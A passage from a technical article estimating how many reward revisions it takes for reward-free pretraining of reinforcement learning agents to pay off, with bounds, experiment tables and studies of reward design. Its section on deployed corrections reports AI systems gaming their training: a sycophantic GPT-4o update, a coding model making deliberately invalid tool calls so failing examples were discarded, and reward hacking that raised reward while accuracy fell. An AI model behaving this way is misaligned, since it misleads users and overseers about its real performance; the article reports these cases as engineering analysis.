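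In practice, a designer computes a policy from the data, watches it, and corrects the reward in response to what it did. The policy depends on chance errors in the data, so the corrected reward does too. Suppose the parcel robot's data happen to understate how often people block a certain lobby. The first policy goes through that lobby, and the designer sees several near misses there. The next reward then puts a lot of weight on what happens in the lobby, which is the part of the environment that the data describe worst.

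A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states, and the data contain 100,000 tries. If the designer picks 500 of those states in advance and gives each a reward of 1, the estimate of the average reward has a standard error of about 0.0016. If someone instead rewards the states that came up more often than expected, about half of them, the estimate is about 0.04 too high, an error 25 times as large. Because errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, reducing this one to 0.0016 would take more than 600 times as much data, which is close to the factor of S in the reward-free bound.

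A real designer is unlikely to do this much damage. To pick exactly the overcounted states, the designer would have to know the true probabilities, and watching a few policies gives only partial information about them. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the original lower bound for reward-free exploration relies on a number of rewards exponential in S. A designer who makes twenty corrections may need much less data than the reward-free bound, but none of these theorems shows how much less.

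The reward-free guarantee holds however the designer chooses the correction. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated environment gives nearly the right return for every policy under every reward at once. Their theorem explicitly covers any number of rewards, even if the designer chooses each one in response to the data. For each reward, the computer may misjudge the best policy's return by up to ε, misjudge the return of the policy it chose by up to ε, and stop planning up to ε short of the optimum. The total shortfall is at most 3ε, and collecting somewhat more data brings it back to ε.

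A designer can also keep the guarantee that needs fewer samples by deciding in advance what kinds of corrections are possible. A policy that is nearly optimal for one reward is also nearly optimal for any reward close to it, so Zhang and colleagues divide the space of all rewards into small cells and ask for a good policy for one reward in each cell. Covering every possible reward this way takes many samples, because a reward has a separate value for every state, action and step. Their bound for covering them all is H⁶S²A²/ε², or H³A times the first table's bound for any reward.

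Covering a few weights takes much less. Suppose that the parcel robot's reward is the average of three features, each between 0 and 1 and each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. Rounding every weight to the nearest 1/2,000 changes the reward by at most 1/4,000 per step, or 0.005 over 20 steps. The best policy for the rounded reward therefore loses at most 0.01 under the exact reward. There are about 8 billion combinations of rounded weights, but the bound of Zhang and colleagues depends on this number only through its logarithm, which is about 23. With four actions and a 5% chance of failure, preparing for all the combinations instead of one raises the bound by a little under half.

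The designer can then retune the weights as often as necessary, in response to anything the robot does, because the guarantee holds for every combination of weights at once. The guarantee no longer applies when a correction adds a feature that wasn't on the list, such as noise. The designer would then need either reward-free data or a new round of exploration with noise on the list. The count therefore depends on how many corrections only tune weights and how many add a new feature.

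Collecting a new dataset after each correction would also restore independence, but the main dataset for reward-agnostic exploration takes about as many episodes as retraining on one reward, so pretraining would never break even.

All this assumes that the designer can write the reward as a formula. Zhang and colleagues show that if the computer has to estimate each reward from noisy samples, such as people's ratings, no finite amount of data is enough for an unlimited number of rewards. With enough sets of ratings, some will be misleading by chance. But the required data grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewards, so this matters little for a few dozen corrections.

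### What the count leaves out

The theorems apply to environments with a finite list of states, and the list grows quickly. If the parcel robot and one pedestrian can each be on any of 100 squares, there are 10,000 states. A second pedestrian makes it a million, and the count for arbitrary rewards also rises to a million, which is more corrections than any designer will make.

Real systems describe states with features instead of listing them all. Steier reports a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes for one reward when rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. For any reward, the survey gives only a bound that is polynomial in d and H, so dividing it by the single-reward bound doesn't give a definite count. Guarantees are largely absent for the kinds of neural networks people train in practice, including those in behavioural foundation models, according to the survey.

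The bounds also describe the worst environments. In the proofs, a single action can lead to a large share of all the states, but a robot on a pavement can reach only a few neighbouring squares in one step. If each action has at most five possible outcomes, the precision argument suggests that preparing for any reward should take about five times as much data as preparing for one, not 1,000 times as much. None of these theorems proves this, but it is a reason to expect a lower count in many physical environments. However, retraining may also need far less data than in the worst case when the reward guides the agent well, which would raise the count.

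Compute matters as well as data, because the computer has to plan again in the estimated environment for each new reward. A standard method works backwards from the last step and averages over all possible next states for every state and action. This takes about HS²A multiplications. With 20 steps and four actions, that is 80 million for 1,000 states, which is quick, but 80 trillion for a million states. Because of this planning, the result is not a zero-shot policy. A behavioural foundation model does most of this work during pretraining, so its compute requirements are quite different.

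The comparison assumes that a designer who retrains discards all the earlier data. Relabeling old transitions would usually reduce the number of new ones needed for each revision, which would lower c_f and raise the count.

### When the data already exist

A company with years of delivery logs may not need to explore. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many logged episodes are enough. They assume that the logs come from one fixed policy, which has some chance of visiting every state that any policy can reach. Their bounds depend on d_min, the average share of steps that the logging policy spends on the state-action pair it visits least, excluding pairs it never visits.

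| Rewards the logs must serve | Logged episodes that are enough |
|---|---|
| One | H²/(d_min ε²) |
| m given rewards | H² log(m)/(d_min ε²) |
| Any reward | H²S/(d_min ε²) |

The power of H is lower than in the exploration bounds because Yin and Wang assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, so every recorded step helps estimate the same probabilities.

The full bound for m rewards also contains the logarithm of HSA/δ, so m makes little difference. With 1,000 states, four actions, 20 steps and a 5% chance of failure, serving 1,000 given rewards takes about 48% more logs than serving one. Serving any reward takes about 1,000 times as many logs as serving one. If the company can't collect more logs, it has to accept less accuracy. The guaranteed shortfall is then about 22% larger for 1,000 given rewards than for one, and about 32 times as large for any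 reward.

Poor coverage can matter more than the number of rewards. If the logs spread evenly over all 4,000 state-action pairs, d_min is 1/4,000. But a correction about pedestrians depends on rare steps, such as those where the robot accelerates toward a nearby person. If only one step in a million is of this kind, d_min is at most one in a million, and the company needs at least 250 times as many episodes.

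Neither approach collects new data, so there is no break-even count in environment steps. Using logs also removes one disadvantage of pretraining. A designer who retrains on the same logs after each revision, like one who corrects a pretrained model, chooses corrections after seeing a policy learned from those logs. The bound for m given rewards therefore covers neither kind of correction unless the designer fixed the possible weights in advance.

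## What have pretraining and per-reward training cost in experiments?

The theorems describe worst cases. In published experiments with simulated robots, pretraining has usually taken one to ten times the resources of training a policy for a single reward, so it would break even after 0 to about 9 reward corrections. This assumes that zero-shot policies perform as well as policies trained for a specific reward. The range also depends on how long researchers chose to train each kind of model. The two studies that report resources for both approaches used the same number of updates for each.

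### Pretraining steps per possible goal

*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, by Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, contains the closest published calculation to a break-even count. Their method, ROVER, pretrains an exploration policy without a reward. It collects transitions, fits a model of the environment to them, and adjusts the policy to visit the states it can reach as evenly as possible. Training on a real reward then starts from this policy.

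Pratticò and colleagues tested ROVER in sets of three to seven connected rooms. They counted the environment steps it needed before its policy visited at least 95% of the states within 20 episodes, and averaged the results over five runs. Any state could later be a goal, so they divided the steps by the number of states and got 63 to 74 steps per goal. They concluded that the extra steps are relatively minor when spread over all the possible tasks.

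The last three columns of this table divide the same totals by the number of goals that somebody actually requests.

| States | Pretraining steps | Per possible goal | Per goal, 1 requested | Per goal, 5 requested | Per goal, 20 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 2,800 | 65 | 2,800 | 560 | 140 |
| 65 | 4,100 | 63 | 4,100 | 820 | 205 |
| 109 | 7,800 | 72 | 7,800 | 1,560 | 390 |
| 130 | 9,600 | 74 | 9,600 | 1,920 | 480 |
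| 153 | 10,800 | 70 | 10,800 | 2,160 | 540 |

The number of training steps per possible goal stays nearly constant because the steps and the states grow at about the same rate. If the number of requested goals is fixed, the steps per requested goal almost quadruple from the smallest set of rooms to the largest. If the designer of the largest set wants only one goal, the steps for that goal are about 150 times the published figure.

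Pratticò and colleagues note that the amount of pretraining per possible goal approaches zero in a continuous space, which has infinitely many possible goals, but they add that practical goals often come from a smaller set. In their continuous maze test, they trained each exploration policy for 250,000 steps, which would be 12,500 steps per goal if divided among 20 goals.

These figures also cover only C_pre. ROVER's policy still needs training on each reward, so the saving per goal is the number of steps needed from scratch minus the number needed when starting from ROVER's policy. The paper plots learning curves for both but doesn't report the number of steps saved. With five rooms, pretraining takes 7,800 steps, so it would break even after about eight goals if it saved 1,000 steps on each, or after one goal if it saved 7,800.

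A saving that large is plausible when goals are far away and the agent learns nothing until it reaches them. In the five-room environment, a standard algorithm trained from scratch for 50,000 steps reached the best score for a goal in the second room, but its average was still far below the best score for goals in the fourth and fifth rooms.

Reusing the stored transitions can save even more. Pratticò and colleagues relabelled ROVER's data for five goals and trained a separate policy for each. One offline algorithm matched the best score on all five after 15,000 updates, without any new environment steps.

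However, the saving can disappear when the reward already guides the agent. In one test, the agent's reward at every step depended on its distance from the target. When the agent could observe its exact state, starting from ROVER's policy gave no significant advantage over starting from scratch, so pretraining would never break even. Pretraining still helped a lot when the agent saw only images, because it had already learned to interpret them. The parcel robot's reward also gives feedback at every step, so its designer should expect less from this kind of pretraining than the figure of 70 steps per goal suggests.

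### A humanoid that learns by acting

Tirinzoni and colleagues report matching budgets for pretraining and single-reward training on the same simulated humanoid. They pretrained a behavioural foundation model with FB-CPR, a form of forward-backward training that also trains the policies to resemble recorded human movement. They used TD3, a standard algorithm, to train a separate policy from scratch for each of 45 rewards, including walking, jumping and crawling.

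Pretraining took 30 million environment steps and 3 million gradient updates, as did each TD3 run. In each cycle, 50 copies of the humanoid collected 500 transitions in total, and then the algorithm made 50 updates. The humanoid acts 30 times per simulated second, so 30 million steps is about 278 hours of simulated movement.

C_pre, C_first and c_f are therefore all 30 million steps. Fitting a task vector uses stored transitions, so c_z is zero and N* = (30 − 30) / 30 = 0. The two approaches use the same number of steps for the original reward, and pretraining uses fewer in total from the first revision onward. If the designer has already trained the first policy, the two approaches need the same number of further steps for one revision.

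A single pretraining run takes 30 million steps. Training TD3 once for each of the 45 rewards takes 1.35 billion, and training it five times per reward, as Tirinzoni and colleagues did, takes 6.75 billion.

This calculation leaves out the motion-capture recordings that FB-CPR needs to learn natural movement, which total about 29 hours, or 3.1 million frames. The TD3 runs used the same recordings, but only to choose starting poses, and a designer could probably use something simpler for that. If each recorded frame counts as one simulated step, N* rises only to 0.1. If it counts as 10 steps, N* is about 1, and if it counts as 100, about 10. Tirinzoni and colleagues used an existing public collection, but they describe motion capture as expensive, and a company with an unusual robot might have to record its own.

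Compute is harder to count because the two kinds of update train different networks. A TD3 update trains one policy network and two value networks. An FB-CPR update also trains the forward and backward networks and a discriminator, which learns to tell the model's movements from the recorded ones. From the published layer sizes, the TD3 networks have about 10.8 million parameters, compared with 25 million for FB-CPR. If compute per update is proportional to the number of parameters, pretraining takes about 2.3 times as much compute as a TD3 run, and N* is about 1.3. This is a rough estimate because it relies on that assumption and ignores the simulator.

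Model size could change the break-even count far more than the recordings do. Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained a version with 288 million parameters, which performed better. If it had the same number of updates, its pretraining used about as much compute as 27 TD3 runs by the same estimate, and the break-even count is about 26. A designer who needs the larger model for acceptable behaviour may therefore have to revise the reward many more times before pretraining saves compute.

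The ratio of environment steps to gradient updates can also differ between algorithms. PHC, another algorithm in the same study, took 300 million environment steps to make 3 million updates, ten times as many steps as TD3 or FB-CPR.

### Models trained on stored data

Most published training times are for offline pretraining, which uses previously collected transitions. They usually don't include the time spent collecting that data.

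Many of these experiments use ExORL, a set of exploration datasets for simulated robots from *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022). Exploring agents collect transitions without a task reward. Researchers then relabel the transitions with a task's reward and train a policy on them. Yarats and colleagues report that a run of 500,000 updates on a single reward takes about two hours on one V100 GPU.

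*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) directly compares the two kinds of training on a newer GPU, the A100. Training on one reward took about four hours, as did training a single forward-backward model for all rewards in the same environment. Conservative versions of that model, which avoid overestimating the value of actions missing from the data, took about 12 hours. Each run made a million updates.

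Forward-backward training can take the same time as single-reward training because an update doesn't go through every possible reward. Each update uses 512 stored transitions and a sample of task vectors to adjust networks of a fixed size. Preparing for more rewards doesn't slow the update, but it spreads the same amount of training over more tasks, which may make the policies weaker.

The break-even count for the ordinary forward-backward model is 0, because C_pre, C_first and c_f are all four hours. For the conservative versions, C_pre is 12 hours, so the break-even count is (12 − 4) / 4 = 2 and pretraining uses less GPU time from the third revision onward. Computing a task vector takes negligible GPU time here.

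Training times also vary between experiments by the same researcher. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jeen reports about 6 hours per environment for an ordinary forward-backward model and about 20 hours for a version with memory, which can help when a robot can't observe everything relevant at once. Dividing these figures by the four-hour run would mix different set-ups, so the table of counts below leaves them out.

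Collecting the data could take more resources than training on it. Touati and colleagues used up to 5 million stored transitions for most environments and up to 10 million for a maze. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* used only 100,000, but sampled them at random from larger datasets. An agent that stopped exploring after 100,000 steps might have seen much less of the environment than the sample covers. The four-hour figure also excludes the compute used by the exploring agents.

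Data collection cancels out of the comparison if each retraining run reuses the same relabelled transitions. If each run collects new transitions instead, the break-even number of reward corrections depends on how many transitions it needs. Suppose exploration takes 5 million steps. Counting only steps, pretraining breaks even after 4 corrections if each new policy would need a million steps, and with no corrections if each would need 5 million.

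A large dataset also doesn't guarantee a good pretrained model. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline model on all 30 million transitions from an FB-CPR run, using the same number of updates. It performed substantially worse than the model trained online. For a complicated robot, even a large set of existing logs may not remove the need for online pretraining.

### More expensive offline models

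Newer methods can take much longer to train. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) introduced BREEZE, which builds on forward-backward representations. BREEZE uses larger attention-based networks, and its policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. It can also generate several candidate actions during training and keep the best, which takes more compute.

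On one A6000 GPU, a million updates took about 20 hours or less in standard settings and up to 39 hours in the heaviest ones. An ordinary forward-backward model took 4 hours on the same GPU, and the conservative versions took 12.

BREEZE may need fewer than a million updates. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found that it typically converged within 400,000 updates, which took 8 to 15.6 hours. After 200,000 updates, or 4 to 7.8 hours, its average score was higher than any of the three older methods reached after a million. Comparing models at a fixed number of updates therefore overstates how much training BREEZE needs.

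The study doesn't include a training time for a policy trained for one reward, so the counts below use the four-hour run from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*. That run used a different GPU, but ordinary forward-backward training took four hours in both studies, so the two GPUs probably run networks of this size at similar speeds.

These costs are still relevant because *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests a newer method on ExORL data and compares it with the FB-CPR humanoid model.

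### The break-even counts

The next table puts these costs into the formula. "Online" means the agent collects new transitions during pretraining, and "offline" means it learns from stored ones.

| Pretraining | Cost measure | C_pre | C_first and c_f | N* | N* if the first policy already exists | Assumption specific to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-CPR, online | Environment steps | 30 million | 30 million | 0 | 1 | Motion capture is free |
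| FB-CPR, online, 25 million parameters | Compute, in TD3 runs | 2.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | Compute is proportional to parameters |
| FB-CPR, online, 288 million parameters | Compute, in TD3 runs | 27 | 1 | 26 | 27 | As above, with the same number of updates |
| Forward-backward, offline | GPU-hours | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Data is free |
| Conservative forward-backward, offline | GPU-hours | 12 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Data is free |
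| BREEZE, offline, 400,000 updates | GPU-hours | 8 to 15.6 | 4 | 1 to 2.9 | 2 to 3.9 | Data is free; single run from another study |
| BREEZE, offline, a million updates | GPU-hours | 20 | 4 | 4 | 5 | As above |
| BREEZE, offline, heaviest setting | GPU-hours | 39 | 4 | 8.8 | 9.8 | As above |

Every row also assumes that the policies are equally good, that retraining starts from random weights, that each model needs only one run, and that obtaining task vectors takes no time or compute. Each offline run used one GPU, so the counts based on elapsed time and GPU-hours are the same. The humanoid has no elapsed-time count because its published budgets are in steps and updates.

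ROVER isn't in the table because its saving per goal is unknown. The offline rows don't list environment steps separately because both approaches use the same stored data.

Most of these counts are far below the 19 revisions in the earlier worked example, which assumed that pretraining takes 20 times as much as a single training run. Only the largest humanoid model has a higher ratio, and that ratio is based on an estimate.

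Most ExORL environments have four standard tasks, equivalent to an original reward and three revisions. Training four separate policies takes about 16 GPU-hours. An ordinary forward-backward model takes 4 and a conservative one takes 12, so both save time. BREEZE takes 20 to 39 hours for a million updates, which is more than training all four policies separately. If it stops after 400,000 updates, it takes less time than separate training in every setting, though only slightly less in the heaviest.

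### What equal training budgets hide

Researchers often give two methods the same number of updates to make a comparison fair, but this doesn't show how many updates each method needs. If a single-reward policy is good enough after half its training, a designer can stop there, and the break-even count rises.

Yarats and colleagues used 500,000 updates for their single-reward runs, half the number used for the four-hour figure. The next table shows how the number of reward corrections needed changes if a single-reward run takes two hours or one.

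| Pretraining time | N* with 4-hour runs | N* with 2-hour runs | N* with 1-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (forward-backward) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 hours (conservative) | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 hours (BREEZE) | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 39 hours (BREEZE, heaviest) | 8.8 | 18.5 | 38 |

The humanoid count is just as sensitive. If TD3 could produce an acceptable policy in 3 million environment steps instead of 30 million, the count in steps would rise from 0 to 9. A designer should therefore set c_f by measuring the resources used until a policy first becomes acceptable.

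Pretraining can also stop too early. In the tests by Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, the average score of the ordinary forward-backward model rose from 266 after 200,000 updates to 310 after 400,000 and 366 after a million. The score was still rising between the last two measurements, so a designer who wants the best available zero-shot policies may need to pretrain for longer than the four hours reported for the model they tested.

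The tables also leave out the time spent finding good settings. Touati and colleagues tuned their settings by hand in one environment and reused them in most of the others. They didn't search separately for each task, partly because it would have been too much work and partly because it would have been close to ordinary training on known rewards. BREEZE has more settings to choose, and its published values differ between environments and datasets. If a designer tries five configurations at 20 hours each, C_pre becomes 100 hours. The number of corrections needed to break even then rises from 4 to 24, assuming that single-reward training needs no search.

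### Real sequences of corrections

None of these experiments measured how many real reward corrections it takes for pretraining to break even. ExORL and the humanoid tests use fixed lists of tasks, and ROVER's tests use fixed goals. Nobody in these experiments watches a policy, decides that its reward is wrong, and writes a new one.

This difference could work for or against pretraining. Standing, running and flipping require quite different behaviour, while two successive versions of the parcel robot's reward might differ only in how much they penalise closeness. A warm start could then save more training, which would raise the break-even count. But a designer may also revise a reward when the policy only needed more training, as with the agent that walked into a pit, and extra revisions favour pretraining.

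The two approaches may not need the same number of corrections. A designer using a pretrained model sees different behaviour from one who retrains, so they may notice different problems and write different corrections. A direct test would have to give several designers the same faulty reward, assign each of them one of the two approaches, and record the total steps, compute and time each designer uses before accepting a policy. The formula uses one N for both approaches, so it could not replace this test if one approach regularly led to more corrections.

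## How often are rewards revised in practice?

Most break-even counts from published experiments are below ten revisions. Whether a designer makes that many depends on what counts as a revision, and studies of reward design count different things.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer asks a language model for eight versions of the reward, trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and asks for eight improved versions. After five such rounds, and 40 candidate rewards, the robot goes into service. A month later people complain that it blocks doorways, and the designer corrects the reward once more.

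| Event | Effect on environment steps and compute | Effect on elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one candidate reward | Adds one training run | Adds one run, unless it trains alongside others |
| One round of revision | Adds a run for each candidate | Adds one run if all the candidates train at once |
| One correction after deployment | Adds as many runs as the correction takes | Adds as many rounds as the correction takes |

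N counts reward corrections and leaves out the original reward, so the 40 policies give N = 39 when measuring steps or compute. When measuring elapsed time, the five rounds give N = 4 if the designer has eight machines to train each round's policies in parallel, and N = 39 if the designer has only one. Candidate rewards count only if someone trains on them. Corrections after deployment also count if the designer pretrained at the start, but a designer who first considers pretraining after launch can count only future corrections.

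### Rewards revised by hand

Practitioners usually design rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) asked research teams how they had designed their driving rewards. All eight teams that described their process had started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

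The resulting rewards still had serious faults. Of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check, seven gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway through than to leaving the car parked. These projects had stopped revising before their rewards were right, so even a full record of their attempts would understate the number of corrections needed.

Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment with 30 people who had reinforcement learning experience, recruited from four US universities. All but one were students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid, where it had to drink at one corner before it could eat at another. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants tried 4.1 distinct rewards on average, which means they made about 3.1 revisions.

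In the end, 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under it did worse than the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. These participants needed at least one more correction. The time limit may have reduced the number of rewards participants tried, since training one agent with a deep learning algorithm took 3 to 11 minutes. But participants also had to train at least three agents, which may have encouraged some to try another reward.

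Some revisions weren't corrections, since participants typically kept editing rewards that already encoded the task. Of all participants, 97% added guidance, although every available algorithm could learn without it. Whether guidance helps depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 of the participants' rewards and, for each algorithm, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The highest tau among the six pairs of algorithms was 0.25, and four pairs were within 0.1 of zero.

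A designer who revises a reward until it works with one algorithm may have to revise it again for another. A pretrained model doesn't learn each new reward by trial and error, so its user could probably skip revisions meant only to speed up learning. But the user might need other revisions when the model's features represent a reward poorly.

Fast feedback may also lead people to revise more. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. After each change, participants immediately saw how the new weights scored a set of recorded landings, without training a policy. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, or 44 times if they also saw a score for how well the reward agreed with an expert's preferences.

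That is more than ten times the number of rewards tried in the grid experiment, though the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to speed. The gap suggests that a designer who gets a policy within seconds will try more rewards than one who waits for training. The extra attempts may improve the final reward, but they don't count as training saved, because the designer would never have trained 50 policies without pretraining.

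Reading a reward is a poor substitute for seeing the behaviour it produces. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the same kind of grid and asked them to choose the better one. 55% of them did no better than chance when they had only the rewards and some ranked examples of behaviour. So designers have good reason to train a policy on each serious candidate.

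None of these experiments follows an experienced team working for months on a real robot. Such a team has more reward terms to adjust, waits longer for each policy, and may have no agreed measure of success. The revision count from a one-hour session with four adjustable numbers can't show how many revisions that team makes.

### Automated reward search

A language model can write rewards faster than anyone can train policies on them. Eureka, the best-known method of this kind, asks a language model for a batch of reward programs, trains a policy on each, and keeps the reward whose policy does best. The model then receives training statistics for that reward and writes the next batch. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) organises the search as a tree instead, so that the model can return to promising rewards from earlier rounds, but it also trains a policy on every new reward.

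*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods under common conditions. Five of the six published methods it compares trained eight candidates in each of five rounds, or 40 policies per search. Each policy trained for a million environment steps, or 20 million in Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks.

Automated search trains more policies than writing rewards by hand does, because new candidate rewards take almost no human effort and are hard to judge in advance. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight rewards passed the initial checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. Someone writing rewards by hand might have tried only one of the eight.

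The figure of 40 is a budget that BIRD fixed in advance, so it doesn't measure how many revisions a task needs. The methods' original settings vary much more. The third column below multiplies candidates by rounds to give the maximum number of policies trained, since some methods reject candidates before training.

| Method | Published candidates per round × rounds | Maximum policies | Policies in BIRD's tests |
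|---|---|---|---|
| CARD | 1 × 3 | 3 | 4 |
| RDA | 4 × 5 | 20 | 40 |
| Eureka | 16 × 5 | 80 | 40 |
| R\* | 16 × 5 | 80 | 40 |
| RF-Agent | 8 × 11 | 88 | 40 |
| REvolve | 16 × 7 | 112 | 40 |

CARD used about a tenth of the environment steps of the other methods. It did worse, but BIRD reports that the gap was smaller than expected given such a large difference in training. BIRD also reports diminishing returns from additional rounds. A designer who wants to limit retraining could probably stop well before 40 policies, which would make pretraining harder to justify.

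The same number of policies can also take very different amounts of time. In a separate test, Eureka tried 16 candidates per task, in rounds of different sizes. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, success was about the same with one round of 16 as with 16 rounds of one. The single large round did worst on the other three, where feedback from earlier attempts helped. Measured in compute, both arrangements give N = 15. Measured in elapsed time with 16 machines, the single round gives N = 0 and the 16 rounds give N = 15.

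Most of this revision doesn't seem to correct a wrong goal. It finds rewards that train better policies without getting closer to the benchmark's own reward. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's, on a scale where 0 means both have the same optimal policies. On the robot-arm tasks, random rewards scored about 0.65, while three of the four methods tested stayed at about 0.2 and the fourth at about 0.3. Each method's average distance rose slightly over five rounds. On a second set of simulated bodies, only CARD's rewards moved closer.

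The benchmark's reward also doesn't perfectly capture what people want. For one humanoid, a scripted policy that hopped backwards earned about as much as the learned walking policies. In Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. After forty policies, the reward was still not acceptable, so a designer who noticed the problem might run another search.

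The researchers also tried starting each policy from the best earlier one, and found no clear improvement in success after a fixed amount of training. The test doesn't show whether this warm start could reach the same success sooner.

### Do these numbers reach the break-even counts?

If each run takes as much training as the earlier counts assume, the 3.1 revisions in the grid experiment would be enough for the ordinary forward-backward model (0), its conservative versions (2) and the smaller humanoid model (1.3). Five rounds give N = 4 in elapsed time, which only equals the count for BREEZE after a million updates. The 39 revisions in a 40-policy search exceed every count in the earlier table, including 26 for the large humanoid model.

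But automated searches often use short training runs. The smaller humanoid model took 30 million steps to pretrain, and its count of 0 was calculated for separate policies that also took 30 million steps each. With the million-step runs used in most of BIRD, the count rises to (30 − 1) / 1 = 29. A search with 40 policies would still exceed that, but CARD's four policies would fall far short. With Assistax's runs of 20 million steps, the count is only 0.5. The count for BIRD is an illustration, because pretraining might take more or fewer steps in its environments.

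Based on the published totals, a 40-policy search used 20 times as many steps on Assistax as on the humanoid tasks but took less compute, about 7.5 GPU-hours compared with 24. If fitting task vectors takes negligible compute, pretraining saves compute within a single search only if it takes fewer GPU-hours than that search on the same hardware. The language model's compute doesn't affect this comparison if it writes and judges the same number of rewards under both approaches.

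Environment step counts may also overstate how much data a search needs. LaRes, another method available in BIRD, pools transitions from all its agents and relabels them for every candidate reward, so training on 40 rewards need not take 40 separate datasets.

### Changing weights and changing terms

Many revisions change only the weights in a sum, which suits a model that represents rewards as weighted sums of features. The BIRD paper suggests that later rounds bring little improvement because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusts their coefficients.

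A pretrained model can handle these revisions with very little computation. The fitted task vector is linear in the reward labels, so the task vector for a reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the vectors fitted to r₁ and r₂. The designer can fit each term once and then try new weights without labelling the states again. As the sample-complexity results showed, the designer can also collect data in advance that covers every combination of a fixed set of weights.

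This works well only if the features can express the terms. The parcel robot's penalty for passing people at full speed was a product that its features could not express, and the fitted weight on speed was only 1/3. If the designer raises that penalty from 2 to 3, the weight on speed falls to 0. This sensible change makes the fitted reward worse, because the robot then earns nothing for moving toward its destination.

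Some faults need a new term or a different way of combining the old ones. Gao and colleagues give the language model one instruction to adjust weights and a separate one to add or remove parts of the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that earned points for desirable behaviour as well as for correct answers. During training its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adjusting the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, so the remedy was to give the behaviour points only when the answer was correct. The reward then depends on a product, as the full-speed penalty does.

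*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects rewards more locally. People compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the faulty reward with that of a reference policy, and the method then changes the reward only for transitions that wrongly received a high one. Such a correction may not match any existing reward term. The designer can still use a pretrained model to fit a task vector to it, but would have to check how much of the correction the vector captures.

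### Corrections after deployment

The evidence on deployed systems comes from individual cases, mostly language models. No published study appears to track how often designers correct the rewards of deployed robots. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes repeated redeployment as part of normal practice, but a new version of a system doesn't necessarily have a new reward.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal. The model became excessively flattering, and three days after the release the company began restoring the previous version. Restoring an old model takes no new training,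 so a designer who can do this may not need to retrain immediately after finding a fault.

Another fault took much longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. The company noticed the habit in November 2025, but found the cause only after several more releases. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had been favouring answers with creatures in them. OpenAI removed that reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to limit the habit. Finding the fault probably took longer than retraining, and reward-free pretraining wouldn't have shortened the search.

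Corrections can also happen while training continues. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that learns from its users' responses and can be updated as often as every five hours. The developers changed how training scored two behaviours. The model had learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples. It had also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead. Neither correction required restarting training, which continued from a model already in use.

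*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, but this doesn't necessarily mean that rewards were revised often. Some environments revealed the answers to the agent, and others contained broken tasks. Many of these faults were in the environment itself, and fixing them might require updating a pretrained model as well.

These cases don't give a rate of reward corrections, and the published break-even counts come from simulated robots, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. For a robot, the number of policies trained for each correction could matter more than the number of corrections. Two corrections a year add two training runs if the designer gets each one right the first time, but 80 if each one leads to a new search over 40 policies.

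## How does the weaker performance of zero-shot policies change the count?

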